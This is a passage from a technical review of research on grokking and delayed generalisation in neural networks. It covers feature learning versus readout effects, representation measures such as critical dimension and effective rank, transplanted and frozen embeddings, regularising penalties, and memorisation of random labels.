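The delay also depends on how well the initial features suit the target, which ε determines in this model. Less suitable features gave a longer delay but a lower final test error, because the network had to learn new ones. Learning this target takes about D² examples with fixed features but about D with learned features, so Kumar and colleagues expected grokking when the number of examples was between D and D².

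To test targets that suited the features to different degrees, they replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. Training and test loss fell together when the target was the top eigenvector. The network grokked when the target was the 70th eigenvector and never generalised when it was the 100th.

Lowering α also removed the delay in a network trained on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed. This is good evidence that output scale controls the delay, but accuracy curves do not show when the features changed. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the proposal with a formal analysis in which the network first approaches the fixed-feature solution quickly, then drifts more slowly towards the one with learned features.

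### Separating the encoder from the readout

If the features stay fixed until a late switch, they should not improve before test accuracy rises. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning* by splitting each network at its last linear layer, f(x) = W φ(x), and tracking the features φ(x) and the readout W with several measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What a large value suggests |
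|---|---|---|
| Critical dimension | Representations of inputs with different labels, after random projection | The classes are hard to separate |
| Probe gap | The accuracy of a new linear probe and of the network itself | The readout makes poor use of the features |
| Alignment gap | How well the features match the labels on training data and on test data | The features suit the training examples better |

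The critical dimension measures how easily a linear rule can separate the representations of all inputs with one label from those of all inputs with another. When both groups are projected onto random directions, it is roughly the number of directions needed for a linear rule to separate them half the time. When the critical dimension is low, even a roughly chosen readout works well.

The critical dimension can rise even when the best readout separates the classes as well as before. Suppose two classes in a plane have their centres at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best readout uses only the horizontal position and is right 97.7% of the time, whatever the vertical spread. A readout tilted by 45° is right 92% of the time if the vertical standard deviation is 1, but only 65% if it is 5. The critical dimension therefore rises with the vertical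 spread.

To measure the probe gap, Chou and colleagues fitted each probe to the network's training examples. If the probe beats the network on test data, the features allow better predictions than the network makes. They trained each probe with a fixed weight decay for only 200 passes over the data, so a better linear readout may exist.

The alignment gap is the alignment between the last layer's neural tangent kernel and the labels on training data, minus the same alignment on test data. The kernel is the similarity between two inputs' representations, φ(x)·φ(x′). Alignment is high when inputs with the same label have similar representations and inputs with different labels do not. Under simplifying assumptions, the alignment reflects how fast a new readout, starting from zero, would begin to reduce its error.

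The gap is a property of the features, because the readout W does not appear in its calculation. A large gap means that the encoder has grouped the training examples by label better than the test examples. Chou and colleagues instead interpret a positive gap as a sign that the readout's updates favour the training examples.

### How much improves before test accuracy rises

Chou and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of 3 coordinates out of 40. They define the onset of generalisation as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. For parity, where guessing already gives 50%, they use a threshold of 60% accuracy.

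Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training data came before the onset, compared with 5% to 50% on test data. The test figures are better evidence, because a network that only memorises can also separate its training examples by label. At the low end of the test range, nearly all of the improvement came during or after the rise in accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from a late switch. The parity transformer is the weakest case, since it clearly grokked in only one of three runs.

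These results are evidence against a strict version of the late switch, in which the features do not improve at all before the switch. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the features improve slowly while the network quickly fits its training set. Kumar and colleagues' experiments also fit the weaker version, since the delay varied continuously with α.

The alignment gap was typically largest between the network fitting its training set and the onset, then shrank as the network generalised. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but those runs differed in several ways at once. For permutation composition, Chou and colleagues lowered the output scale and also raised the training share from about 40% of the table to 75%. More training data should reduce the gap whatever causes grokking.

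The critical dimension depends on the shape of each class's group of representations. Chou and colleagues call this group a manifold. They measured each manifold's radius and dimension, how closely the centres of different manifolds align, and how closely their directions of spread align. Radius and dimension fell in both architectures. In fully connected networks, the centres became more aligned and the directions of spread less so, while the reverse happened in transformers. The two architectures may therefore separate the classes in different ways. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether aligned directions of spread make separation easier or harder, so the meaning of this difference is unclear.

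Studies of other networks found more abrupt changes. In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024), the neural tangent kernel of image classifiers moved away from its initial state well before test accuracy rose. Manifold capacity, which is inversely related to critical dimension, rose sharply with test accuracy. It did not rise sharply when generalisation was not delayed. A kernel can change in ways that only help to fit the training set, which may be why it was a poorer guide to generalisation than manifold capacity.

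*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) also describes a sudden change, here on modular addition. The effective dimensionality of the representation stayed high for most of training and then collapsed near the transition, most strongly in the deepest hidden layer. Effective dimensionality usually counts the directions a representation occupies, regardless of labels, so it need not change with the critical dimension. Whether features appear to change gradually or suddenly depends partly on the measure.

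### Handwritten digits with enlarged weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by training on only 1,000 of its 60,000 training images and enlarging the initial weights. To explain why generalisation was delayed, they plotted the lowest training loss they could reach at each weight norm. Above a certain norm, training loss was close to zero, but test loss was lowest near that norm and higher at larger norms. A network with large initial weights therefore fits its training set quickly but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them. Over a range of settings, the delay was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay.

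Liu and colleagues acknowledged that enlarging the weights seems somewhat artificial. They also found that results on MNIST depend little on the representation. They blended each image with an ideal code in which every pixel equals the digit's label, using blends that ranged from the raw image to the pure code. With all 60,000 images, training and test loss hardly changed. A similar change to the number embeddings for an addition table had a large effect on test loss.

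Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial weights six times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the features were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout had overfitted. They therefore call this grokking spurious and attribute it to a badly fitted readout of deteriorating features.

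If they are right, this example fits neither simple account of grokking, because the features neither stayed fixed nor improved steadily. Its final test accuracy was also only about 80%. Liu and colleagues had already set a low standard in an earlier version of the experiment, where they counted a run as generalising at 60% validation accuracy.

Chou and colleagues compare the network's 80% accuracy with that of a support vector machine, a classifier that often uses a fixed kernel, which they say easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task. They give no source or training-set size for this figure, and it does not match published results for 1,000 images. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) reports that a support vector machine on raw MNIST pixels has an error rate of 8.2% with 1,000 training images, 2.2% with 20,000 and 1.7% with 40,000. A fair comparison is therefore about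 92% accuracy against 80%. The network still does poorly, but about a third of the original 18-point gap comes from comparing it with a classifier trained on far more images.

In the control run, Chou and colleagues both returned the initial weights to their normal size and raised the number of images to 10,000. The delay and the warning signs disappeared, but we cannot tell which change was responsible. Liu and colleagues had found that either change can reduce the delay, but they did not measure whether the features were getting worse.

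### Double descent under label noise

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again during training, while training loss keeps falling. Chou and colleagues reproduced it with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave 10% or 20% of the training images a wrong label and kept those labels fixed throughout training.

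While test accuracy was declining, the probe's accuracy levelled off, the critical dimension rose and the alignment with the labels fell. The probe was more accurate than the network on correct labels, so the readout was using the features poorly. When test accuracy began to recover, the alignment with the noisy training labels became stronger than the alignment with the correct ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the features first deteriorate and that the wrong labels then dominate the readout's updates.

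This control is cleaner than the one for MNIST. Training with the same settings but no wrong labels removed both the double descent and the warning signs. Label noise therefore produces both, but the comparison does not show that the worsening features cause the rise in test error. The account also does not explain why test accuracy recovers, since closer alignment with wrong labels would not by itself improve it.

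### Embeddings that keep compressing

Features can also go on changing long after a network generalises. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of number embeddings, which estimates how many independent directions they occupy. If σᵢ is the strength of the embedding matrix along its i-th main direction (its singular value) and qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼ σⱼ², then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ).

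This equals k when k directions are equally strong and the rest are empty.

Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the total weight norm constant within each run and varying it between runs. After reaching 90% test accuracy, the networks took a median of 18,000 more steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication to complete nine tenths of the remaining fall in rank. This was about as long as they had taken to generalise. The delay depends on how close to its final value the rank must be, but it was always at least 10,000 steps.

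When the networks generalised, their effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. Networks with similar effective ranks at that point can also finish with very different ones. On addition, the networks with the two smallest weight norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they generalised, but final ranks of about 42 and 12. Those that finished at about 42 still reached about 99% test accuracy, so near-perfect accuracy does not require compact embeddings.

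The lag varies with the architecture. In a smaller experiment, Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales activations, to a transformer, and the share of the compression completed before generalisation fell from 87% to 25%. A plateau does not guarantee that the rank has settled. In some fully connected networks, it levelled off at about 22 and much later fell to about 4.

### Why timing does not establish cause

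A change that starts after test accuracy has risen cannot have caused the rise. An earlier change might have caused it or might be a by-product of something else. Weight decay, for example, could compress the embeddings and weaken memorised answers at the same time, without either effect causing the other.

The order of events also depends on how researchers date them. Chou and colleagues place the onset near 5% test accuracy on most tasks, Truong uses 90%, and Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use 95%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, trained on addition modulo 97, the effective rank of the weights into the hidden layer began to fall about 1,900 steps before the 95% point, when test accuracy averaged 34%. It fell fastest about 900 steps after that point. The compression could therefore count as early or late, depending on whether researchers date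 it by when it started or when it was fastest.

Some apparent changes in the features come from the measure itself. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of a weight matrix a fully connected network needs to keep 99% of its test accuracy. The number fell from 110 to 65 out of 128 after the network generalised. But the network still needed 122 directions to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. The margin between right and wrong answers had grown, so removing directions could change the outputs without changing the answers. In the transformers, the count based on outputs also fell, from 27–53 directions per matrix to 8–13, so those networks did come to rely on fewer directions.

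Networks that fail to generalise can also be used to check whether a measure tracks generalisation. In the transformers, the effective rank of the weights into the hidden layer fell by about 60% in runs that generalised and by 15% to 23% in runs that only memorised. Periodic structure in the weights increased even in networks that never generalised, so its growth was not a reliable sign of later generalisation.

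Mehendale and Chopra tested whether compression causes generalisation by limiting the rank of a weight matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product AB, whose inner dimension caps its rank, and compared each capped product with one that imposes no limit. The table shows how many of the five transformers generalised and the average step at which those runs reached 95% test accuracy.

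| Maximum rank | Cap on weights into the hidden layer | Cap on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 (14,100) | 5 (18,050) |
| 32 | 5 (14,350) | 1 (15,750) |
| 24 | 4 (16,312) | 4 (16,312) |
| 16 | 3 (16,417) | 0 |
| 8 | 1 (12,500) | 0 |

After training, the transformers needed only about 13 directions of the weights into the hidden layer and 8 of the embeddings, so most of these caps allowed enough directions for the solution. Yet none of the caps clearly sped up generalisation, and 15 of the 20 runs with capped embeddings failed to generalise. A few averages were faster, but they exclude the runs that failed.

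Writing a matrix as a product changes training even without a cap on its rank, so the capped product needs to be compared with an uncapped one. In the fully connected network, writing the first layer as an uncapped product cut the time to generalise from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. Capping the rank at 32 raised it to 4,100. Comparing the capped network only with the ordinary one would have suggested that low rank speeds up generalisation, when the cap had slowed it down.

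Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their experiment is good evidence that low rank alone does not make generalisation happen earlier. It is weaker evidence about compression that develops during training, because capping the rank from the first step may also block directions that the network needs temporarily while it finds the solution.

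## Replacing, freezing and reshaping features

The most direct way to test whether features affect generalisation is to change them while keeping the task the same. Researchers have supplied features by hand, copied them from other networks, frozen them during training, and added penalties that reshape them. These changes can affect whether and when a network generalises. Most also change something else, such as the number of weights or the size of the activations.

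### Four codes for the same numbers

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues compared four input encodings for addition modulo 113. With each encoding, they trained a three-layer fully connected network on 25% of the input pairs.

| Code | Values per number | What it encodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 | Only which number it is | Grokking |
| Text embedding | 128 | General information about the number, from an OpenAI text model | Grokking |
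| Binary | 7 | The number's size | Steady improvement on new pairs |
| Fourier | 14 | Its position on seven circles | Fits and generalises at the same time |

For each code, they searched for the initial weight scale, learning rate and weight decay that brought the network to 90% validation accuracy soonest, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the delay with one-hot inputs. The Fourier code used the first seven primes as its frequencies, so it did not have to match the frequencies of any trained network.

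The two codes that avoided the delay are also the shortest. A pair of numbers takes 14 input values in binary and 28 in the Fourier code, but 226 in one-hot form. Prieto and colleagues had removed the delay with short random codes, so length may explain part of the difference.

The binary code's short length cannot explain the whole effect, because the code was just as short for multiplication and did not remove the sharp transition there. Binary digits show which numbers are close in size, which helps with addition, but multiplication depends on a different ordering of the numbers. A code is therefore good only for particular tasks.

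Xu, Ni and colleagues also tracked how much the network's neural tangent kernel changed from one epoch to the next. The pattern was similar for all four codes, although only two produced grokking. The researchers concluded that a late exit from the fixed-feature regime may not be the only cause of grokking's delayed generalisation.

### Embeddings from a smaller network

Choosing a code by hand requires knowing the task. Xu, Ni and colleagues instead obtained one by training a small network on the same examples. They then gave the large network the embedding table

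E = A·B,

where A starts as the small network's embeddings and B starts as random numbers. Training adjusts both. For modular addition, the small network had 4-dimensional embeddings and 16 hidden units, and the large one had 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 hidden units. The large network then generalised with almost no delay and became more accurate than the small one.

Embeddings from a small fully connected network also sped up the training of a transformer with eight layers. Xu, Ni and colleagues took the embeddings when the small network had reached only 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took about 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer without the embeddings.

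Writing an embedding table as a product can itself speed up training, as Mehendale and Chopra found for a weight matrix. Comparing large networks that all use the product form therefore gives a better test of how much the content of the embeddings matters. Xu, Ni and colleagues made this comparison with embeddings from eight points in the small network's training, between epochs 100 and 2,000. The higher the small network's test accuracy at that point, the better the large network did. The large network came close to perfect accuracy with little delay only if the small network had already grokked. The method therefore moves the delay to a network that takes little compute to train.

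### XOR with three neurons

A network that classifies only 75% of inputs correctly can still have learned features that allow nearly 100% accuracy. Xu, Ni and colleagues showed this in a noisy version of XOR. Each input has 80,000 coordinates. The first two are +1 or −1, and their product is the label. The rest are noise of +0.05 or −0.05, with a combined squared length of about 200, compared with 2 for the two useful coordinates. With 400 training examples, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons fitted the training set by epoch 5 but began to generalise only around epoch 80.

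The small network had three hidden ReLU neurons. XOR has four combinations of the useful coordinates, and Xu, Ni and colleagues proved that a network with three such neurons can never classify more than 75% of inputs correctly. In the trained network, the weights on the first two coordinates pointed in the directions (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the other weights were small. An input with both useful coordinates equal to 1 turns on none of these neurons.

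The large network receives the neurons' summed inputs before negative values become zero. Without noise, these are:

| Useful coordinates | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The case that the small network could not handle now has its own code, because neuron 3 gives −2. The two classes still have the same average, so no linear readout can separate them, but a network with a hidden layer can. The embedding also reduces 80,000 coordinates to three and removes most of the noise.

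Xu, Ni and colleagues proved that, with these features held fixed, a sufficiently wide network fits every training example after a single gradient step, with high probability. Its test error is then at most e^(−c·log² n) for some constant c, where n is the number of examples. The theorem assumes that the small network has found three of the four directions and that its weights on the noise are small. They checked both assumptions in experiments but did not prove them. With only one neuron, the transfer failed because both classes had positive and negative values of the single feature.

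### Borrowed and frozen layers

Features learned on one task can help or hinder learning another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took embeddings from a transformer that had grokked one operation modulo 97, froze them, and trained the rest of a new transformer on another operation. Embeddings from addition sped up training on subtraction, and vice versa. For 2a + b, a network trained from scratch needed half of the possible examples to generalise, but one with frozen embeddings from addition needed only 30%. With frozen embeddings from multiplication, the network did not generalise with any share of the examples they tested.

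*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports a similar benefit for closely related tasks. Embeddings learned on sums of two numbers reduced the number of training steps needed to learn sums of three or four.

Yet transformers can also grok with frozen random embeddings, as Furuta and colleagues found for addition, subtraction and multiplication. They embedded 97 numbers in 128 dimensions, so the random vectors were almost certainly linearly independent. The next layer can then act as a learned embedding, as AlquBoj and colleagues note for one-hot inputs, so freezing the embedding table does not necessarily stop a network from learning features. In the small fully connected network of *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, however, freezing random embeddings suppressed grokking. The two networks differ in too many ways to tell why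 freezing affected them differently.

Jia compared the contributions of different layers by copying parts of a transformer trained on a + b modulo 113 into a new one-layer transformer for 2a + b. The copied weights were starting values, rescaled to match the overall size of fresh random weights. The table gives the average number of steps, over 12 seeds, to reach and hold 90% validation accuracy, counting failed runs as 30,000 steps.

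| Parts copied | Steps |
|---|---|
| None | 27,950 |
| Inner layers | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 4,221 |
| Readout | 2,596 |
| Embeddings and readout | 1,675 |
| Embeddings and inner layers | 1,354 |
| Readout and inner layers | 1,158 |
| All three | 1,058 |

Copying only the inner layers didn't help, probably because they depend on a particular encoding of their inputs and outputs. Copying the readout helped more than copying the embeddings. A copied readout already contains the Fourier features of every answer, which gives the earlier layers a specific target. The size of the copied weights also matters. With only the embeddings copied, training took about 18,000 steps without rescaling, instead of 4,221.

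Features can also get worse after a network has generalised. Jia continued training two-layer transformers at the full learning rate, and their test accuracy fell from 98% to a low of 19% on average. Restoring the earlier inner layers raised accuracy to 66%, whereas restoring the embeddings and readout did not help. A new readout fitted to the features at the low point reached only 50%, compared with 99% before the fall, so the features themselves had deteriorated.

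In one-layer transformers, freezing the embeddings and readout prevented most of this drop. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes the same remedy for one-layer networks trained with Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices. In five runs with both parts frozen after generalisation, accuracy never fell below 95%.

### A trained encoder with a new decoder

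In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) used interventions to separate the encoder from the readout, and argues that useful features can form long before the network produces correct answers. The task is one step of the Collatz map, which sends an even number n to n/2 and an odd number to 3n + 1. A six-layer transformer encoder receives the digits of n, and a six-layer decoder generates the digits of the answer. Most of the experiments used base 8 and numbers up to 10,000.

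Halving is a local operation in any even base b. If dᵢ is the i-th digit of n, counted from the right, then the i-th digit of n/2 is

eᵢ = ⌊dᵢ/2⌋ + (dᵢ₊₁ mod 2)·b/2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 80 is 120 in base 8. The middle digit of the answer is 2/2 = 1 plus 4, because the digit to its left is odd. The answer is 050, or 40 in decimal. Computing 3n + 1 is harder because a carry can pass through many digits.

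By step 2,000, a linear probe on the encoder could classify n as even or odd with 99.7% accuracy, but only 38% of the network's answers were correct. Accuracy rose much later on odd numbers than on even ones, and overall accuracy jumped around step 44,000.

Gomezjurado then froze the encoder of a fully trained network and trained a new decoder on it. This combination reached 70% accuracy at step 24,000, compared with step 66,000 when both parts started from scratch. The reverse combination, a frozen trained decoder with a new encoder, got worse during training. Gomezjurado also kept the trained encoder but reset the decoder to its weights from step 2,000. Accuracy began to rise immediately and reached 97.6%, compared with 86.1% for joint training over the same number of steps.

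The gain in final accuracy did not hold up when Gomezjurado repeated the experiments with two other random seeds for the training data.

| Seed for training data | Joint training | Trained encoder, new decoder | Trained encoder, reset decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 86.1% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Second | 94.4% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Third | 96.4% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

Joint training finished ahead in both repeats, by a wide margin in one. The faster start was more consistent, occurring in all three networks with a new decoder and two of the three with a reset decoder.

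### Were the early features good enough?

Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder learns its features early and that the decoder causes most of the delay. But the transplanted encoder came from a network that had finished training, so its success shows that a decoder can learn quickly from mature features. It doesn't show whether the features at step 2,000 were good enough for this.

The reset experiment arguably supports the opposite view. The reset network started with the same decoder that the original network had at step 2,000, but its encoder was finished and frozen, while the original network's encoder was at an early stage and still changing. Only the original network went through a long plateau. If the early encoder had already contained everything the decoder needed, replacing it should have made little difference. Perhaps the encoder continued to improve during the plateau, or perhaps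 a decoder learns faster when its inputs stop changing. Training a new decoder on an encoder frozen at step 2,000 would help decide between these explanations.

The probe is also weak evidence of early learning, because parity is an easy feature in base 8. A number is even exactly when its last digit is even, so the encoder only has to preserve information about one input symbol. The remainders after division by 4 and 8 also depend only on the last digit, and probes could read them by step 2,000. The next binary digit of n depends on the second-to-last base-8 digit, and a probe for it started at 68% and peaked near 96% only around step 130,000. This suggests that some features form late, although the probe used an average over all digit positions, which may have hidden information that the decoder could use.

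The decoder was also using parity before accuracy jumped. When Gomezjurado removed the parity direction from the encoder's output during the plateau, accuracy fell by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the jump, the same removal lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. However, parity only determines which rule to apply, which is a small part of computing 3n + 1.

### Other bases and another task

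The choice of base greatly affected accuracy on the same Collatz task. Gomezjurado trained networks in 15 bases for 500,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these bases.

| Base | All numbers | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| 8 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 99.8 | 87.3 |
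| 24 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 48 | 93.7 | 97.4 | 90.0 |

Gomezjurado attributes the best results to bases divisible by both 2 and 3, in which halving is local and carries in 3n + 1 tend to end sooner. Bases 6, 12, 18 and 24 all exceeded 99%, which fits this explanation, but base 4 did too, and base 48 did not.

Base 3 is hard for a different reason. A number is even when the sum of its base-3 digits is even, so the network has to combine every digit to choose the right rule. The same is true of bases 9 and 27, where accuracy was about 92%, but numbers in those bases have fewer digits.

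An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, which penalises bases with long numbers. If each digit independently has a 99% chance of being right, 87% of 14-digit answers and 97% of 3-digit answers would be correct. This can't account for the complete failure in binary, where accuracy peaked at 56% and then fell to zero, while the effective dimensionality of the encoder's representation dropped from 5.2 to 1.0. Changing the base changes both the input and the output, so the comparison does not show whether the encoder or the decoder benefits.

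Features learned on the Collatz task transferred poorly to computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. A new decoder on a frozen Collatz encoder reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a network trained from scratch. In the other direction, a new decoder on a frozen GCD encoder reached 9.5% on the Collatz task, compared with 86.1% from scratch. Gomezjurado cautions that the input formats differ, since the Collatz task takes one number and the GCD task takes two. An encoder trained on one format may fail on the other even if the tasks share useful features.

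### Penalising extra dimensions

Researchers can also change the features during training by adding a penalty to the loss. Kazanskii, in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised variation outside the main directions of a representation. If μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the variances of a layer's activations along its principal directions, the penalty for that layer is

μ_{d*+1} + μ_{d*+2} + …,

where d* is the number of directions left unpenalised. For addition modulo 97, this reduced the time a fully connected network needed to generalise from about 362,000 steps to 6,900, a speed-up of 52 times. The gain in transformers was between 1.5 and 2 times on three tasks.

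The figure of 52 depends on a slow baseline with a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 1.0, without the new penalty, cut the time to about 27,000 steps, and the penalty was about four times as fast as that. The penalty also harmed wider transformers. At a width of 128, all five ordinary networks generalised, but only one of five did with the penalty. Kazanskii used the same d* = 4 at every width, so a larger value might have worked better.

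The speed-up seems to conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's finding that limiting the rank of weight matrices did not help. One difference is that they imposed their limit from the first step, while Kazanskii's penalty worked best on addition when it began at step 2,000. Starting at step 500 roughly tripled the average time to generalise, although results varied widely between runs.

Low dimensionality alone is not enough for generalisation. In the ordinary fully connected networks, the effective dimensionality of the last hidden layer had halved by about step 19,000, but the networks that generalised took about 283,000 steps on average to do so.

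### Penalising activation size

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, controlled the length of the activation vector h instead, with the penalty

(1/d)(‖h‖ − √d)²,

where d is the number of units in the layer. The penalty discourages a network from lowering its loss merely by lengthening its activations. Prieto and colleagues had used a similar idea when they removed the part of the gradient that only enlarged the weights.

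On addition modulo 97, a fully connected network generalised after 2,460 epochs with the penalty and 15,540 with strong weight decay, so the penalty was about six times faster. The speed-up was 1.5 times in a small transformer and 2.3 times in a transformer with 10 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The size of the first speed-up is uncertain, because a second comparison in the paper, on the same task, gives 6,167 epochs for the penalty. In that comparison, a network with layer normalisation and no penalty took 8,000 epochs, so much of the benefit may come from controlling activation size, whatever the method.

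Tiwari and colleagues report that their penalty raised the effective rank of the representation from 135 to 443, whereas Kazanskii's penalty was designed to compress the representation. If both reports are right, lower dimensionality cannot be the general reason for faster generalisation. But the reported ranks are doubtful, because Tiwari and colleagues say they measured them over batches of 256 inputs, which by their definition limits the rank to at most 256.

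The paper describes its evidence as correlational, because the penalty limits activation size, changes the rank, flattens the loss surface and speeds up the formation of Fourier features all at once. The penalty gave no benefit on a small character-level language model trained on Shakespeare, where validation loss rose slightly, from 1.585 to 1.608.

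## Image networks trained on true and on random labels

Researchers searched networks trained on modular addition for known features. They can't do this with an image classifier, but they can replace its training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

### The same network fits both

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The table shows runs without weight decay or randomly cropped images. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

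| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

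Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 59.8% after training on the true labels without regularisation.

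These results undermined explanations of generalisation based on capacity, the range of labellings that a model can fit. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the best agreement the model can achieve with random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many labellings. A small value guarantees that training and test error are close. A network that can fit every random labelling has the maximum value of 1, which gives no useful limit on the gap between its training and test error.

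The same objection applies to any explanation that ignores the labels. The small Inception network had the same architecture, images and training procedure in both runs, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if these networks could represent only simple functions, they would have had high training error on random labels.

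Zhang and colleagues also designed a network that can memorise any labels for n images with 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values per image. It first projects each image onto one direction, chosen only to give every image a different number, whatever the image shows. The first hidden unit responds to all the images, the second to all but the one with the lowest number, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time in the same order, because each new unit leaves the answers for lower-numbered images unchanged. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights.

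Weight decay mattered much less here than on many algorithmic tables. Adding it to the small Inception network raised test accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to only 86.0%. Changing the features had a larger effect. A kernel method fitted to the true CIFAR-10 labels from raw pixels, without regularisation, had a test error of 46%. When Zhang and colleagues first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, fixed filters, the error fell to 17%, close to the trained Inception network's 14%. A suitable architecture can therefore supply many good features for these photographs without learning them.

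Small weights did not reliably indicate good features either. On handwritten digits, a fixed wavelet transform halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the smallest weights that fitted the training set from 220 to 390.

### Shared patterns come first

Arpit and colleagues observed in 2017 that networks fit simple patterns first. When only some of the labels are random, a network learns the real patterns before it memorises the random labels, so test accuracy rises early in training and then falls.

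Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, studied this sequence in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with half of the labels randomised. Early in training, the networks assigned many of the relabelled images to their true classes, even though they were being trained to predict the random labels.

The gradient helps to explain why. Gradient descent changes the readout weight from unit j to class c in proportion to the average, over the training set, of

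(L_c(x) − P_c(x)) · (φⱼ(x) − φ̄ⱼ).

Here L_c(x) is 1 if image x has the label c and 0 otherwise, P_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to c, and φ̄ⱼ is the unit's average activation. At the start of training, P_c(x) is nearly the same for every image, so its contribution averages out. The remaining term depends on how much the unit's average activation for images labelled c differs from its overall average.

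Images with the same true label share visual properties, so a unit's average activation for a true class can differ greatly from its average over all images. Images with the same random label are unrelated, so their individual differences from the overall average mostly cancel. In this experiment, about 250 images share each random label, and the average of 250 unrelated activations typically differs from the overall average by 1/√250, or about 6%, of a standard deviation. If a true class shifts the unit's average activation by half a standard deviation, that shift is about eight times as large.

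This argument may also explain why networks trained on addition tables often memorise first. In a full table modulo p, each number appears once with each answer, so the average one-hot input is the same for every answer. So while the hidden units respond almost linearly to their inputs, the correct answers produce no stronger signal than random ones. The network has to learn features that combine the two numbers before it can benefit from the rule.

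### Where memorisation appears

To find out which layers memorise, Stephenson and colleagues grouped the images with randomised labels in two ways, by their random labels and by their true classes. They measured each layer's manifold capacity, which is high when a linear rule can easily separate the groups.

When test accuracy peaked in VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, the true classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. The groups based on random labels were near the lowest possible capacity in every layer. By the end of training, the last few layers separated the random groups much better and the true classes less well. The earlier layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by true class.

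Stephenson and colleagues then reset individual layers of the fully trained network, one at a time, to their weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best accuracy reached during training. The three linear layers after it kept their final weights, so memorisation in VGG-16 was not confined to the readout.

The results were less clear in other networks. Rewinding the last layer of AlexNet recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding the last convolutional layer all the way to its random starting weights gave the best test accuracy. This benefit came from undoing the layer's training, since random weights contain no useful early features to restore.

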